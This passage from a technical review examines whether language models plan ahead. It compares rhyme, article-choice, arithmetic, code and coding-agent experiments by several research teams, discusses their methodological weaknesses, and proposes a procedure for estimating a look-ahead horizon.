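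The strength of the interventions is a harder problem. To change the output, Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well below zero instead of switching them off, and to inject new ones at much more than their usual strength. They suspect they had to overcompensate because each intervention captures only part of a mechanism. But a strong enough push could also make the model do something it never normally does. The rhyme study does not give the strengths it used or compare its results with those from randomly chosen features. The choice of feature can also matter a great deal. In one of the small models Jacopin tested, replacing one injected feature with another changed the increase in a word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, although the word remained improbable.

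This objection applies most to the injections. Haiku had no reason to end a poem about boxes of books with "rabbit", so the 25 poems show that it can write towards a given ending, but not that it usually does. The objection applies less to the suppression experiment, because the researchers did not supply "habit", which was already a candidate in the graph of a run without any intervention. The graph for "like" also came from such a run. These results make it likely that Haiku planned this line, even if the injections exaggerate how strongly such a plan controls the text.

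### A look-ahead of about one line

"Rabbit" is the seventh word after the line break, and probably the eighth token, because Haiku's tokenizer uses a separate token to mark a capital letter. In the published lines from the other poems, the last word comes between five and twelve words after the break.

At about this distance, Ma and Rui's probes failed on ordinary text but did much better on rhymes, probably because preparing a particular word is unusually useful for completing a couplet.

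Haiku may be able to plan more than one line ahead, since a couplet never requires it to look further than that. Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether it had planned anything for a third or fourth line. Anthropic's summary calls the result powerful evidence that models may think on "much longer horizons" than one word. The result supports this for a line of verse, but it isn't evidence of planning over a page.

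The method may also be difficult to extend to longer plans. Haiku had separate features for "rabbit" and "habit", so the researchers could suppress one and watch the model switch to the other word. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that a fixed set of features could represent more complicated plans this way. They suppose that a model would have to combine features, and they leave open how it might do so.

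## Repeating the rhyme test on open models

Only Anthropic can inspect the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so other researchers have repeated the rhyme test on models whose weights anyone can download. Their conclusions conflict. Maar and colleagues described planning as universal in models with at least one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that even a 14-billion-parameter model seldom planned far ahead in a couplet. Nainani and colleagues concluded that a small Google model improvises the carrot couplet that Haiku had planned. Ma and Rui found that the line break plays a causal role, as it does in Haiku, in only one of 14 models.

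The studies differ more in their conclusions than in their results. In most models that can rhyme, changing the activation at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme. Changing the activation at the line break has the same effect in very few of them. Researchers disagree mainly about whether the first result is evidence of a plan, and about how to test the words that lead up to the rhyme.

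### Changing the rhyme from the end of the first line

Maar and colleagues wanted a method that did without transcoders, because training one takes days on an expensive processor even for a model of modest size. A page on Manifund, a site where the project raised money, puts the computing bill for the experiments at $600 to $800. They chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "night", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these to calculate steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. The vector for changing family C<sub>1</sub> into family C<sub>2</sub> is

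$$s_{C_1 \to C_2} = m\,\big(\bar{x}_{C_2} - \bar{x}_{C_1}\big), \qquad m = 1.5$$

Here x̄ is the average activation over a family's training lines, at one layer and one token. The multiplier m is slightly above 1 because the averages are imprecise and a somewhat larger vector worked more consistently. The researchers added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and kept whichever layer and position had the greatest effect. The model then wrote a second line 1,000 times for each of 20 pairs of families.

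Steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models rhyme without steering. It fell well short of that rate only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are poor at rhyming even without steering. In one example, the first line ends in "a bird's wing", and Gemma 2 9B continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "night", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

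Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 985 first lines, which the larger Qwen3-32B had written on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a shared vowel counts as a rhyme. They used transcoders to look for features that represent sounds. Qwen3 has separate features for the vowel and the final consonant of "-ayed", for instance, rather than a single feature for the whole sound. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the strengths of the original rhyme's features by −3 and the strengths of a different rhyme's features by 7. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

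That effect is weaker than the one averaged vectors produced, but the rule for selecting rhyme features missed many of them. The intervention therefore probably left part of the old rhyme in place and added only part of the new one.

Ma and Rui patched activations instead of steering. They wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines differ only in the last word. The two words in each pair have similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". In one test, the line ended "alone into the dark", and they replaced the activation at "dark" with the one from "night". A Gemma model then wrote "and then she saw a strange and eerie light". Because "dark" and "night" mean nearly the same thing, a change of subject cannot explain the new rhyme. Replacing the activation with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence, almost never produced the new rhyme.

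### A plan, or a look back at the rhyme word

A model could rhyme without preparing, by attending to the last word of the first line only when it needs a rhyme. Changing that word's activation would then be much like editing the prompt, so the intervention would succeed in any model that rhymes, even one in which the rhyme affects nothing before the final word.

The layers at which these interventions work support this objection. Ma and Rui made the swap from "dark" to "night" at the lowest layer, where an activation holds little more than the word's identity. Maar and colleagues also found that steering on the last word typically works in the lower layers.

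Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen3-14B rhymes a second line of verse with the first. The model writes most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that respond to the last few tokens of a line of verse become active and direct attention to the end of the first line. Attention then copies the sound features from there into the second line, which makes a rhyming word more likely.

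They tested this account by changing the features. When they strengthened the near-the-end features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon, sometimes several times over, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the same features, the larger models rhymed in fewer than 20% of couplets that they had previously rhymed correctly. Redirecting just five attention heads away from the end of the first line also did considerable damage. (An attention head is one of the units, working in parallel within a layer, that carry information between positions.)

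Gemma 2 9B works in a similar way, according to Maar and colleagues. Two of its heads attend throughout the second line to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but they make a real difference to the next token only at certain points, usually late in the line. The researchers examined four couplets at the point where the steered and unsteered versions first differed, two to five words before the end. Undoing the steering but keeping the output that these two heads had produced under it recovered 59% to 93% of the effect on the next token. MLPs in later layers turn what the heads have copied into specific words.

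So the two teams describe much the same mechanism but classify it differently. Under Maar and colleagues' definition, the rhyme sound can count as a plan because it is a property of the goal word. But the word the model has just read also has that sound, whether or not a second line follows. To show that the model is doing more than looking back at that word, researchers need evidence that it had narrowed down the ending before it began the line, or that the coming rhyme shaped the line well before its end.

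Steering between two rhyming words comes closer to such a test. Maar and colleagues gave two Gemma models a first line ending in "quite tight" and steered at the newline towards either "night" or "light". The probability of the chosen word moved by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Information about the sound alone could not have favoured one word over the other, so the larger model apparently can use something more specific at that position. They report this for only one first line, though, and the steering vectors may also have carried the difference in meaning between darkness and light. They suspect that planning for a particular word develops only in larger models.

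### Whether the words in between prepare for the rhyme

If a model looks back only when it reaches the last word, the rest of the line should be no better suited to the required rhyme than to any other. Maar and colleagues checked this with what they call regeneration:

1. The model writes a second line as usual, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", after a first line ending in "brick".
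2. The researchers remove the first line and the word "trick".
3. The model supplies a new last word without having seen the word it was meant to rhyme with.
4. They count how often this word belongs to the original rhyme family, and compare that with how often other families turn up.

Every model did better than this chance level. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own rhyme. The required rhyme had therefore influenced the earlier words, which would not happen if the models considered the rhyme only when choosing the last word.

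But beating chance is a low standard, and the test doesn't show how early in the line the preparation begins. The result could also reflect subject matter rather than rhyme, because many words in the "night" family, such as "light" and "bright", have related meanings. A vector averaged over lines that end in them may make the model write about light, and a line about light is more likely to end in "light" even if the model chose no word for its rhyme. Ma and Rui used near-synonyms that would be a good remedy, but they did not apply the regeneration test to them.

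Hanna and Ameisen reached the opposite conclusion with a different test. They took two versions of each second line, one written normally and one written under steering, and cut the last word from both. They then let the model finish each version with the first line and the steering still in place. If the steered version had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the normal one, but the rates were about the same. When they switched the steering off, the model ended the steered lines in the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so words supposedly written for the new rhyme also suited the original one.

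The comparison figure for normally written lines was close to 100%, but it is inflated because the researchers selected couplets the model had already rhymed correctly.

Steering did change the words in between. Steered lines departed from the originals earlier than ordinary randomly sampled lines did in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but not in the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models. Changed wording is weak evidence that a model is preparing for the new rhyme, because the wording can change without suiting that rhyme any better.

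The two tests measure different things, which probably explains most of the disagreement. A model with access to the rhyme can end almost any line with a rhyming word. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, so the model kept that access, which could have hidden a modest amount of preparation in the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed that access, so their test can detect a slight tendency towards the rhyme. Together, the results suggest that the words before a rhyme make it more likely but don't rule out a different ending.

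Some of that preparation is probably confined to short phrases. In a small minority of Qwen3-14B couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found a feature for a particular word that became active slightly early, such as one for "night" before the model wrote "in the night". They then used such features to steer models in simple children's stories. Some continuations then included whole new phrases, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, stayed coherent and adapted the phrase around it.

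Nainani and colleagues applied a stricter criterion, which requires both future-token encoding and precursor influence, to a single couplet. Given the line about the carrot, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions at any point in this line. The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the final word. Other features represented sounds such as "et" and the idea of compulsion in "had to grab", and the researchers think the model combined these late to produce "habit".

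They present improvisation as a working hypothesis, and their search could have missed a plan. They searched a set of features that reproduced at least 60% of the model's prediction, so a relevant feature might lie outside that set. Their criterion would also exclude a feature for a rhyming sound that influenced the whole line without encoding a particular later word.

### Information at the line break

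The newline has no sound, so the model must have moved any rhyme information there or computed it. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line from activations at different positions. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes at the newline did clearly better than probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the accuracy gap between the two positions grew from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to eight billion parameters, Ma and Rui could not distinguish the gap from zero.

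They then patched each position, taking 20 samples for each of the five pairs of prompts. The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when they replaced the activations in every layer at once:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
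| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly use the rhyme information that a probe can read at the newline. A probe can also succeed when the model hasn't chosen an ending, because a probe that detects that the first line ended in "fright" can often predict "night". Anyone monitoring these two models with probes alone would have concluded that they had a plan at the newline, even though the information read there has no detectable effect on what they write.

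In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, patching a single layer at the newline produced the new rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because there were only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. In the lower layers, patching works at the last word and not at the newline, and around layer 30 this reverses. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors on many more prompts. Steering at the newline succeeded 85% to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40 of this model and had no real effect in the other two large ones.

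To find out how the information reaches the newline, they looked for heads that attend strongly from there to the last word. They changed the activation at the last word, recorded each head's resulting output at the newline, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise unmodified run. Inserting the outputs of five heads in layers 28 and 30 produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the 63% achieved by replacing the whole activation. There were so few prompts, however, that the interval for that share extends past 100%. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. Including more heads did not help, and with 15 the rate dropped to 32%.

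Three of the five heads put at least 95% of their attention on the last word, and patching the MLPs at the newline had no effect. This looks more like copying a sound to the newline than choosing an ending. The result shows that Gemma-3-27B uses rhyme information stored at the newline, but not that it has chosen a word by then. The evidence on this point is stronger for Haiku, because the features at its newline represented whole candidate words.

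Ma and Rui also raise the possibility that the newline matters only when someone inserts an artificial activation there. Maar and colleagues have evidence against this from an experiment without steering, in which the newline held only what the model had put there. They prevented Gemma 3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the newline, or to both. The model still rhymed well when only one was blocked but could not complete the task well when both were, so it seems able to get the rhyme from either place.

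Gemma 2 9B is the other model in which Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the newline. One of its features responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the newline after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme. It stays inactive at the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond specially to the newline, which is consistent with newline steering failing in that model.

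An effect at a single position isn't enough to replicate the Haiku result, as a fifth study shows. Jacopin tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in April 2026 reported reproducing Haiku's single effective position. One Gemma prompt had three complete lines of verse and ended with "And found a hidden passage", a fourth line missing only its last word. Injecting a feature for "around" at the final token raised the probability of that word from about one in 20 million to 46%, while injecting it anywhere else had no effect. The final token comes immediately before the rhyme, so the look-ahead is only one token. According to a note added in July 2026, the newline has no causal effect in either model.

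### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Models | Where the researchers intervened | What they looked for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, 1B to 32B | Last word or newline, whichever worked better | New rhyme appears, and the words before it make it likelier than chance | All models plan |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | New rhyme appears, and the new line suits it better than the old line did | Larger models plan forward, with little backward planning |
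| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features at positions before the rhyme | One feature encodes the later word and changes the words before it | Improvisation |
| Ma and Rui | 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word and newline separately | Patching the newline changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B has a planning site at the newline |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Every token of the prompt | Injected word becomes more probable | Works only just before the rhyme |

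The studies mostly agree where they made the same measurement. Two teams independently found that the newline matters in Gemma 3 27B but hardly matters in the Qwen3 and Llama models. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of position. Maar and colleagues count success at the last word as evidence of planning, whereas Ma and Rui describe the same result as a model conditioning on the word it must rhyme with.

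The claim that planning is universal therefore holds only in a limited sense. There is good evidence that the rhyme influences a few of the words before it in every model that Maar and colleagues tested, but little evidence that most open models have an ending ready when they begin the line, the behavior that made the Haiku result striking. The look-ahead is about eight tokens when counted from the end of the first line, but only two to five words in the four couplets from Gemma 2 9B when counted from the point where the rhyme begins to affect the wording.

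### What changes with model size

Larger models rhyme better, and Maar and colleagues report that all their measures of planning rise with the ability to rhyme. These correlations weaken when the analysis includes only couplets that the model can rhyme reliably. Patching the last word produced the new rhyme 1% of the time in Qwen3-0.6B and 76% in Qwen3-32B, but the smallest Qwen models can hardly rhyme, and a model that cannot rhyme will fail this test whether or not it plans.

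Size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the newline. Within Gemma-3, the effect jumps from nothing at 12 billion parameters to 67% at 27 billion. But the older Gemma 2 9B also shows it, while Llama-3.1-70B doesn't, despite being more than seven times as large. Chat training doesn't explain the effect, since the base versions of both Gemma models show it too. Ma and Rui leave open what in the architecture or training of Gemma-3-27B makes the difference. Haiku doesn't help settle this because Anthropic has not published its size.

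Hanna and Ameisen consider the backward-planning results at 8 and 14 billion parameters encouraging but mostly negative. They expect larger models to plan short phrases more reliably.

None of this shows that larger models plan further ahead. Maar and colleagues measured how early in the second line steering first changed the model's preferred next token, and model size affected this much less than it affected their other measures. The rhyme influences the line more strongly in larger models, but its influence doesn't start much earlier.

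The trend may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, since none of these studies tested models above 70 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen also switched off Qwen3's written reasoning, which many current models use by default. A model that can write out candidate rhymes first has less need for an unwritten plan.

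## Testing for plans in grammar, question answering and code

A model writing a couplet has a whole line to prepare for the rhyme, and most open models seem to use little of it. English grammar can be used to test planning over a much shorter span. To write "an" before "accountant", a model needs to represent the noun, or at least its opening sound, one word early.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

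Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". About three-quarters of the answers take "a". They measured recall for each article, meaning how often the model chose it when the answer required it. Every model scored above 80% on "a". The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always chose "a", so they scored zero on "an". Recall on "an" rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 80% at 14 billion.

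Even the small models usually produced the expected noun when the researchers supplied the right article, so they did not fail because they were unable to predict the noun. Some models also produced it up to 40% of the time after the wrong article, so a model's preference for a noun can be strong enough to override the grammar.

The researchers searched at "is", the last token of the prompt, for features that promoted the expected noun or responded mainly to texts containing it. Setting these features to zero on prompts the model had answered correctly made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five on prompts it had got wrong made "an" much more likely. This worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models too, where far fewer of the noun's features were active on failed prompts than on successful ones. Neither change had much effect on "a", which a model can write by default. Zeroing randomly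 chosen features occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them never helped.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly, with no step from noun to article. They repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, which blocks indirect effects. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying by five now lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the influence therefore passes through later features, including some that promote "an".

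These later features seem to need a context that already calls for an article. When the researchers used the noun features to steer models in children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied what passes from the noun to the article. They adapted the Future Lens method to read the coming noun from the activation just before the article. In three models of one to three billion parameters, the right token was among the top five about 90% of the time. They also found one direction that separates words by their opening sound, not their spelling, so that "hour" falls with "apple" and "university" with "banana". They mapped this direction back to the position before the article and changed the activation h along it:

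$$\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot s)\,s + \alpha s$$

Here, s is the mapped direction, with length 1, and α is the average value found before the other article. At the best layers, this flipped the article in 84% to 90% of cases (86% in Llama-3.3-70B).

Kim and Lee kept only Wikipedia passages on which the model had already predicted both the article and the next word correctly, so their results describe the mechanism when it works, not how often it works. This selection may explain why such small models succeed where small Qwen3 models always wrote "a". The steering was effective only in the last few layers, where the choice of article is nearly fixed, and they did not report whether the noun also changed. Their evidence for a link between sound and article is strong, but the case for a plan rests more on Hanna and Ameisen's noun features.

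### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

The model could write "an accountant" without planning if it treats the phrase as one long word and finishes it once begun, as it would finish "New York". To address this possibility, Hanna and Ameisen use a task in which the two words don't form a natural unit. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to write "is" before "1" and "are" before any larger number.

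The results were similar to those for "an". Models with at least eight billion parameters always chose "is" when it was correct, while smaller ones mostly wrote "are" whatever the answer. The smaller models could do the subtraction, since they went on to write things like "there are 1 dog". Zeroing the features for the answer made "is" less likely and multiplying them made it more likely. Blocking indirect effects again weakened the interventions, though less than with "an".

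This rules out the idea that the model is only completing a stock phrase. The model may still work out that the answer is singular without having determined the number itself. A feature that responds to "1" could represent either the number or only the fact that the answer is singular.

Maar and colleagues tried to separate the two in Gemma 3 27B. One of their prompts says that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and asks how many are left. When they steered towards "1" at the question mark, the model wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. Adding "is" to the prompt never made the model answer "1", so on this prompt the steering vector must have carried something about the number.

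The rest of the test gives weaker evidence of planning. Over all the prompts with the answer 3, steering changed the verb in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. There were ten test prompts for each answer, so if the keys prompt was one of them, it accounts for nearly all of the change in the verb. In the opposite direction, steering changed "is" to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed "1" to "3". Steering seems to have changed the grammatical number there without changing the planned answer.

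Results in other languages vary. In Chinese, a counted noun takes a particular measure word, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen swapped noun features between ten such sentences, and the measure word changed to the expected one in up to 52% of cases. In Spanish, recall of the feminine article "la" never exceeded 60%, and the interventions had little effect because few noun features were active. Qwen3 may simply be weak in Spanish. Kim and Lee's method, which concerns sound rather than gender, flipped 75% of articles in a French model and 66% in an Italian one. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, in common and useful cases, without a general planning mechanism.

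### Steering towards an answer

Maar and colleagues also tested ordinary question answering, using pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart" that take different articles. For each noun, they wrote 13 questions to calculate a steering vector and five more for testing, and for each pair, seven neutral questions that either noun could answer. They added the vector at one token at or near the end of the question and counted the nouns and articles in the model's answers.

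In all 23 models, steering changed the choice of article in the expected direction. When Maar and colleagues steered a question about eyes towards "heart", for example, "an" became rarer and "a" more common. The target noun appeared much less often than when they asked for it directly, although steering worked quite well on the neutral questions. They suspect this is because the planned answer is spread over several positions. The unsteered part of the question also points to the original noun, which would weaken the effect even if there were no plan.

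The test has two limitations. The researchers counted answers that contained "a" or "an" anywhere, so some of the articles may have belonged to other nouns. Steering at the end of a question may also change what the question seems to the model to be about, much as changing the last word of a line changes the word to rhyme with. In that case, a model steered towards hearts would write "a heart" by whatever means it normally uses to answer a question about hearts. Hanna and Ameisen's interventions are more specific, because they alter features for the noun at the token immediately before the article.

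### Searching for plans in programs

A program gives a model more to prepare for, since an early line can commit it to an algorithm. Nainani and colleagues used a public set of short Python tasks called Mostly Basic Programming Problems, each with tests that the code must pass. They took 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solved. Testing every feature was out of the question, because 26 layers of about 16,000 features give over 40 million combinations of feature and position in a 100-token text. They narrowed the search as follows:

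1. For a token the model is about to write, find a small set of features that accounts for most of the model's prediction. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. Keep the features that promote some later token of the program, and group those that promote the same token at the same layer and position.
3. Subtract each group, and keep it as a candidate plan if this removes the later token and changes the code before it.
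4. Work backwards through the text to find the earliest feature whose removal still has this effect.

The researchers classed 13 tasks as planning and 11 as improvising, and left 36 undecided. Programs constantly reuse names and symbols, so the later token can easily be in the prompt already. Some subtractions also wrecked the output, including one that made the model write "the" over and over. Because 60% of the tasks were undecided, the 13 planning cases don't show how often the model plans.

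One of the 13 is a function that sorts a list of pairs by their second value. The model wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the "1" selects the second value because Python counts from zero. When the model was about to write the comma, a feature at "sorted" was already promoting "1". When the researchers subtracted the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. The function then sorted by the first value and failed its tests. They interpret this to mean that the model writes the comma so that it can write the "1" later.

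The intervention changed the program's structure, but the feature may not represent a plan for this task. It is in the lowest layer, which holds little information beyond the current token. Python programmers often follow "sorted" with this expression, so the feature could link "sorted" to "1" in any program. Running the same check on a task that asks for sorting by the third value would help test this. If the feature were just as strong there, it would reflect a common pattern in Python code rather than the instructions.

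The table compares the three planning examples that Nainani and colleagues describe in detail:

| Task | Later token | Earliest feature | Apparent look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number from a list of digits | "sort" | Layer 17, at the tab before the first line of code | About 3 tokens |
| Sort pairs by second value | "1" | Layer 0, at "sorted" | 11 tokens |
| nth tetrahedral number | "2" | Layer 0, at "find" | More than 160 tokens |

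The digits example is the most convincing of these. The feature is in a higher layer and appears after the model has read the whole task, and subtracting it made the model look for the largest single digit instead of sorting the list.

### The tetrahedral-number example

A tetrahedral number counts the balls in a triangular pyramid, and the nth one is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The model wrote this formula with the first bracket at token 180 and the "2" some tokens later. Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for "2" to a feature on the word "find", at token 18. Taken at face value, this would be by far the longest look-ahead found by intervention in any of these studies.

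The feature at token 18 cannot hold a plan for the "2" in the formula, because the prompt has not yet named the task at that point. The prompt first tells the model that it is an expert Python programmer, then reads "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". If the opening marker is token 0, token 18 is "find". Attention draws only on earlier positions, so nothing at "find" can depend on the word "tetrahedral". Another task in the same study, about tuples divisible by k, has exactly the same prompt up to and including "find", so the activations at token 18, including the feature's, must be identical in both tasks.

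The feature still met both criteria. Nainani and colleagues required only that "2" be among the ten tokens the feature promotes most, and a general feature could easily meet that requirement. Subtracting the feature at "find" can also disturb everything the model later computes from that position. The effect of the subtraction therefore shows that the final program depends on the activation at "find", as it depends on much of the prompt, but it doesn't show that the activation contains a plan.

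The paper's main text gives the suppressed token as "2", but the appendix lists it as "1". The model's replacement code was `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1`, which contains a "1" but no "2". If the appendix is right, the suppressed token still appeared in the code, and the case fails the paper's own test.

The model may still have planned the formula after reading the task. If it did so at the word "return", just before the first bracket, it planned the "2" about 15 tokens ahead. To find such a plan, researchers could search only the positions after the task description, or discard any feature that is equally active in a different task.

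The strength of the interventions is also a concern, because a model that writes a failing program after a strong subtraction may have lost its plan or may just be writing worse code. Nainani and colleagues subtracted feature directions at strengths of 60 to 100 and reported no comparison with random features. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) reports that on the same set of programming tasks, also with Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature could repair an unfinished program but could also break a correct one. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) reports that steering worked in 9 of 45 settings in the code models it examined, mostly at strengths large enough to damage the output.

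### Base and instruction-tuned models

Nainani and colleagues then gave the 24 classified tasks to the base version of Gemma-2-2B. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks (54%). The instruction-tuned model solved all 24, because the researchers had selected tasks it could solve.

The gap is probably not due to chance. If the base model's six failures were unrelated to the labels, all six would fall among the planning tasks only about 1% of the time. But the planning tasks may also be harder in other ways, which could explain the gap even if planning doesn't.

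The researchers also ran their search on the base model and concluded that it plans but sometimes picks the wrong target. On the tetrahedral task, the base model wrote the incorrect formula 1 + 2(n − 1), with features active for both "2" and the minus sign. When they suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the correct formula. They infer that instruction tuning helps the model choose between competing plans. A simpler explanation is that suppressing the minus sign ruled out the wrong formula, since the correct one has no minus sign. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had planned either formula.

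In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, instruction-tuned Qwen3 models were much better than the base models at choosing "is" but slightly less reliable at choosing "an". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, since the article task resembles ordinary text and the verb task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

### Predicting an agent's later edits

A coding agent works through a task over dozens of steps, reading files, editing code and running tests. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained linear probes on the activations of two recent open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, to predict whether the program would pass its tests some number of steps later. They scored the probes by how often they rank a passing program above a failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Laguna on two sets of real software tasks,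 the scores were:

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents have a "latent programming horizon" of about 25 steps. Each step can include many tokens of reasoning and code, so the horizon would be far longer than any found in grammar or verse.

However, the median run had 52 steps and only two edits, and the researchers carried each test result forward until the next edit. The program is therefore often unchanged 25 steps later, so a probe that reads the current state will often predict the future one even if the model isn't looking ahead. The slight success at 50 steps could also come from recognising easy tasks. Silva and colleagues retrained their probes on shuffled labels, which rules out neither explanation. A better control would score the probes only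 where the test result changes between the current step and the predicted one, and compare them with a predictor that knows the current result and the text so far.

The probes also do not establish what Ma and Rui call a causally active planning site, because Silva and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the later edits changed. They acknowledge this and leave the experiment to future work.

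## Estimating how far ahead a given model plans

Claims about how far language models look ahead range from one word, in the choice between "a" and "an", to more than 160 tokens, for a supposed plan at a point before the model had read its task. Much of this range comes from differences in tasks and standards of evidence. Comparing two models, or checking whether training has shortened a model's planning horizon, therefore requires using the same method for each measurement.

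### A procedure that gives a number

Researchers could combine the methods from the rhyme and grammar experiments as follows:

1. Choose a task in which a later word depends on something the model has already read, as a rhyme does. Write versions in which that word comes at different distances k from the position under test, such as 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens.
2. At each distance, train a probe to read the later word from the activation at that position, and compare it with a predictor that sees only the text.
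3. At each distance, replace the activation with one from a prompt that leads to a different word, let the model write on, and count how often the new word appears.
4. Repeat the replacement in ways that should have no effect, such as at a neighbouring token or with an activation from unrelated text.
5. Report the largest distance at which the real replacement clearly beats these controls.

As a formula, the estimate is

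$$\hat{H} = \max\{\,k : \ell_k > c_k\,\}$$

where ℓ<sub>k</sub> is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate at distance k, and c<sub>k</sub> is the upper end of the interval for the control. Using only the control's average would be too lenient. If the control never succeeded, a single success in the real test would be enough to pass.

This is an estimate of look-ahead only. Planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense would also require a test of the words in between.

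Rewriting the task is a better way to change the distance to the target than moving the replacement closer, because a plan may be available at only one position. In Ma and Rui's tests, replacing activations at the opening words of the second line never changed the rhyme, even in Gemma-3-27B, where the same replacement at the line break often did. An experimenter who tested only those opening words, which are closer to the rhyme, would have found no look-ahead.

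Reporting the largest distance also makes false positives more likely. With hundreds of combinations of layer, feature and distance, a few will pass by luck. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) guards against this in a test of planning without written reasoning. It credits a model with planning at a given depth only if guessing would produce a score that high less than once in 100,000 tries. Researchers can also choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

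Small samples do the opposite. Suppose a replacement works 10% of the time and the control never works. With 100 independent prompts, the replacement's interval runs from about 6% to 17% and the control's from 0% to 4%. These don't overlap, so the effect passes. With 20 prompts, the intervals are 3% to 30% and 0% to 16%, which overlap, so it fails. Two teams could therefore report different horizons for the same model because one used more prompts.

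### Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B

Ma and Rui's results let us carry out most of this procedure at one distance. The line break comes about eight tokens before the rhyme on average. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activation there worked 63% of the time at the best layer (interval 48% to 78%). The same replacement at the comma just before the line break had almost no effect, and replacing the outputs of randomly chosen attention heads at the line break had none. The effect clearly passes the procedure's test, so the estimate is at least eight tokens.

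Replacing every layer at once gave a similar figure, so the choice of the best layer doesn't explain the result. But the distance is approximate, because the average of eight comes from the couplets used for probing, whereas the replacement tests used five other pairs of prompts. In the published examples of successful replacements, the rhyme came six to nine words after the line break. Ma and Rui ran their tests with zeros and with unrelated text at the last word of the first line only, so a full version of the procedure would repeat them at the line break.

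They tested only a distance of eight tokens, which doesn't show where the effect ends. Researchers could look for the end by using stanzas in which the first line rhymes with the third, which would roughly double the distance, and then trying longer rhyme schemes.

For Qwen3-32B, replacing every layer at the line break produced the new rhyme 1% of the time, with an interval from 0% to 5%. The procedure therefore finds no look-ahead at eight tokens on this task, though the model might still pass at three or four. An experimenter who also counted replacements at the last word of the first line would conclude that the model plans about nine tokens ahead, but those replacements may only change the word it has to rhyme with.

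### Several horizons for one model

Researchers have tested Qwen3-32B in enough ways to show how much the estimate depends on the task and the criterion:

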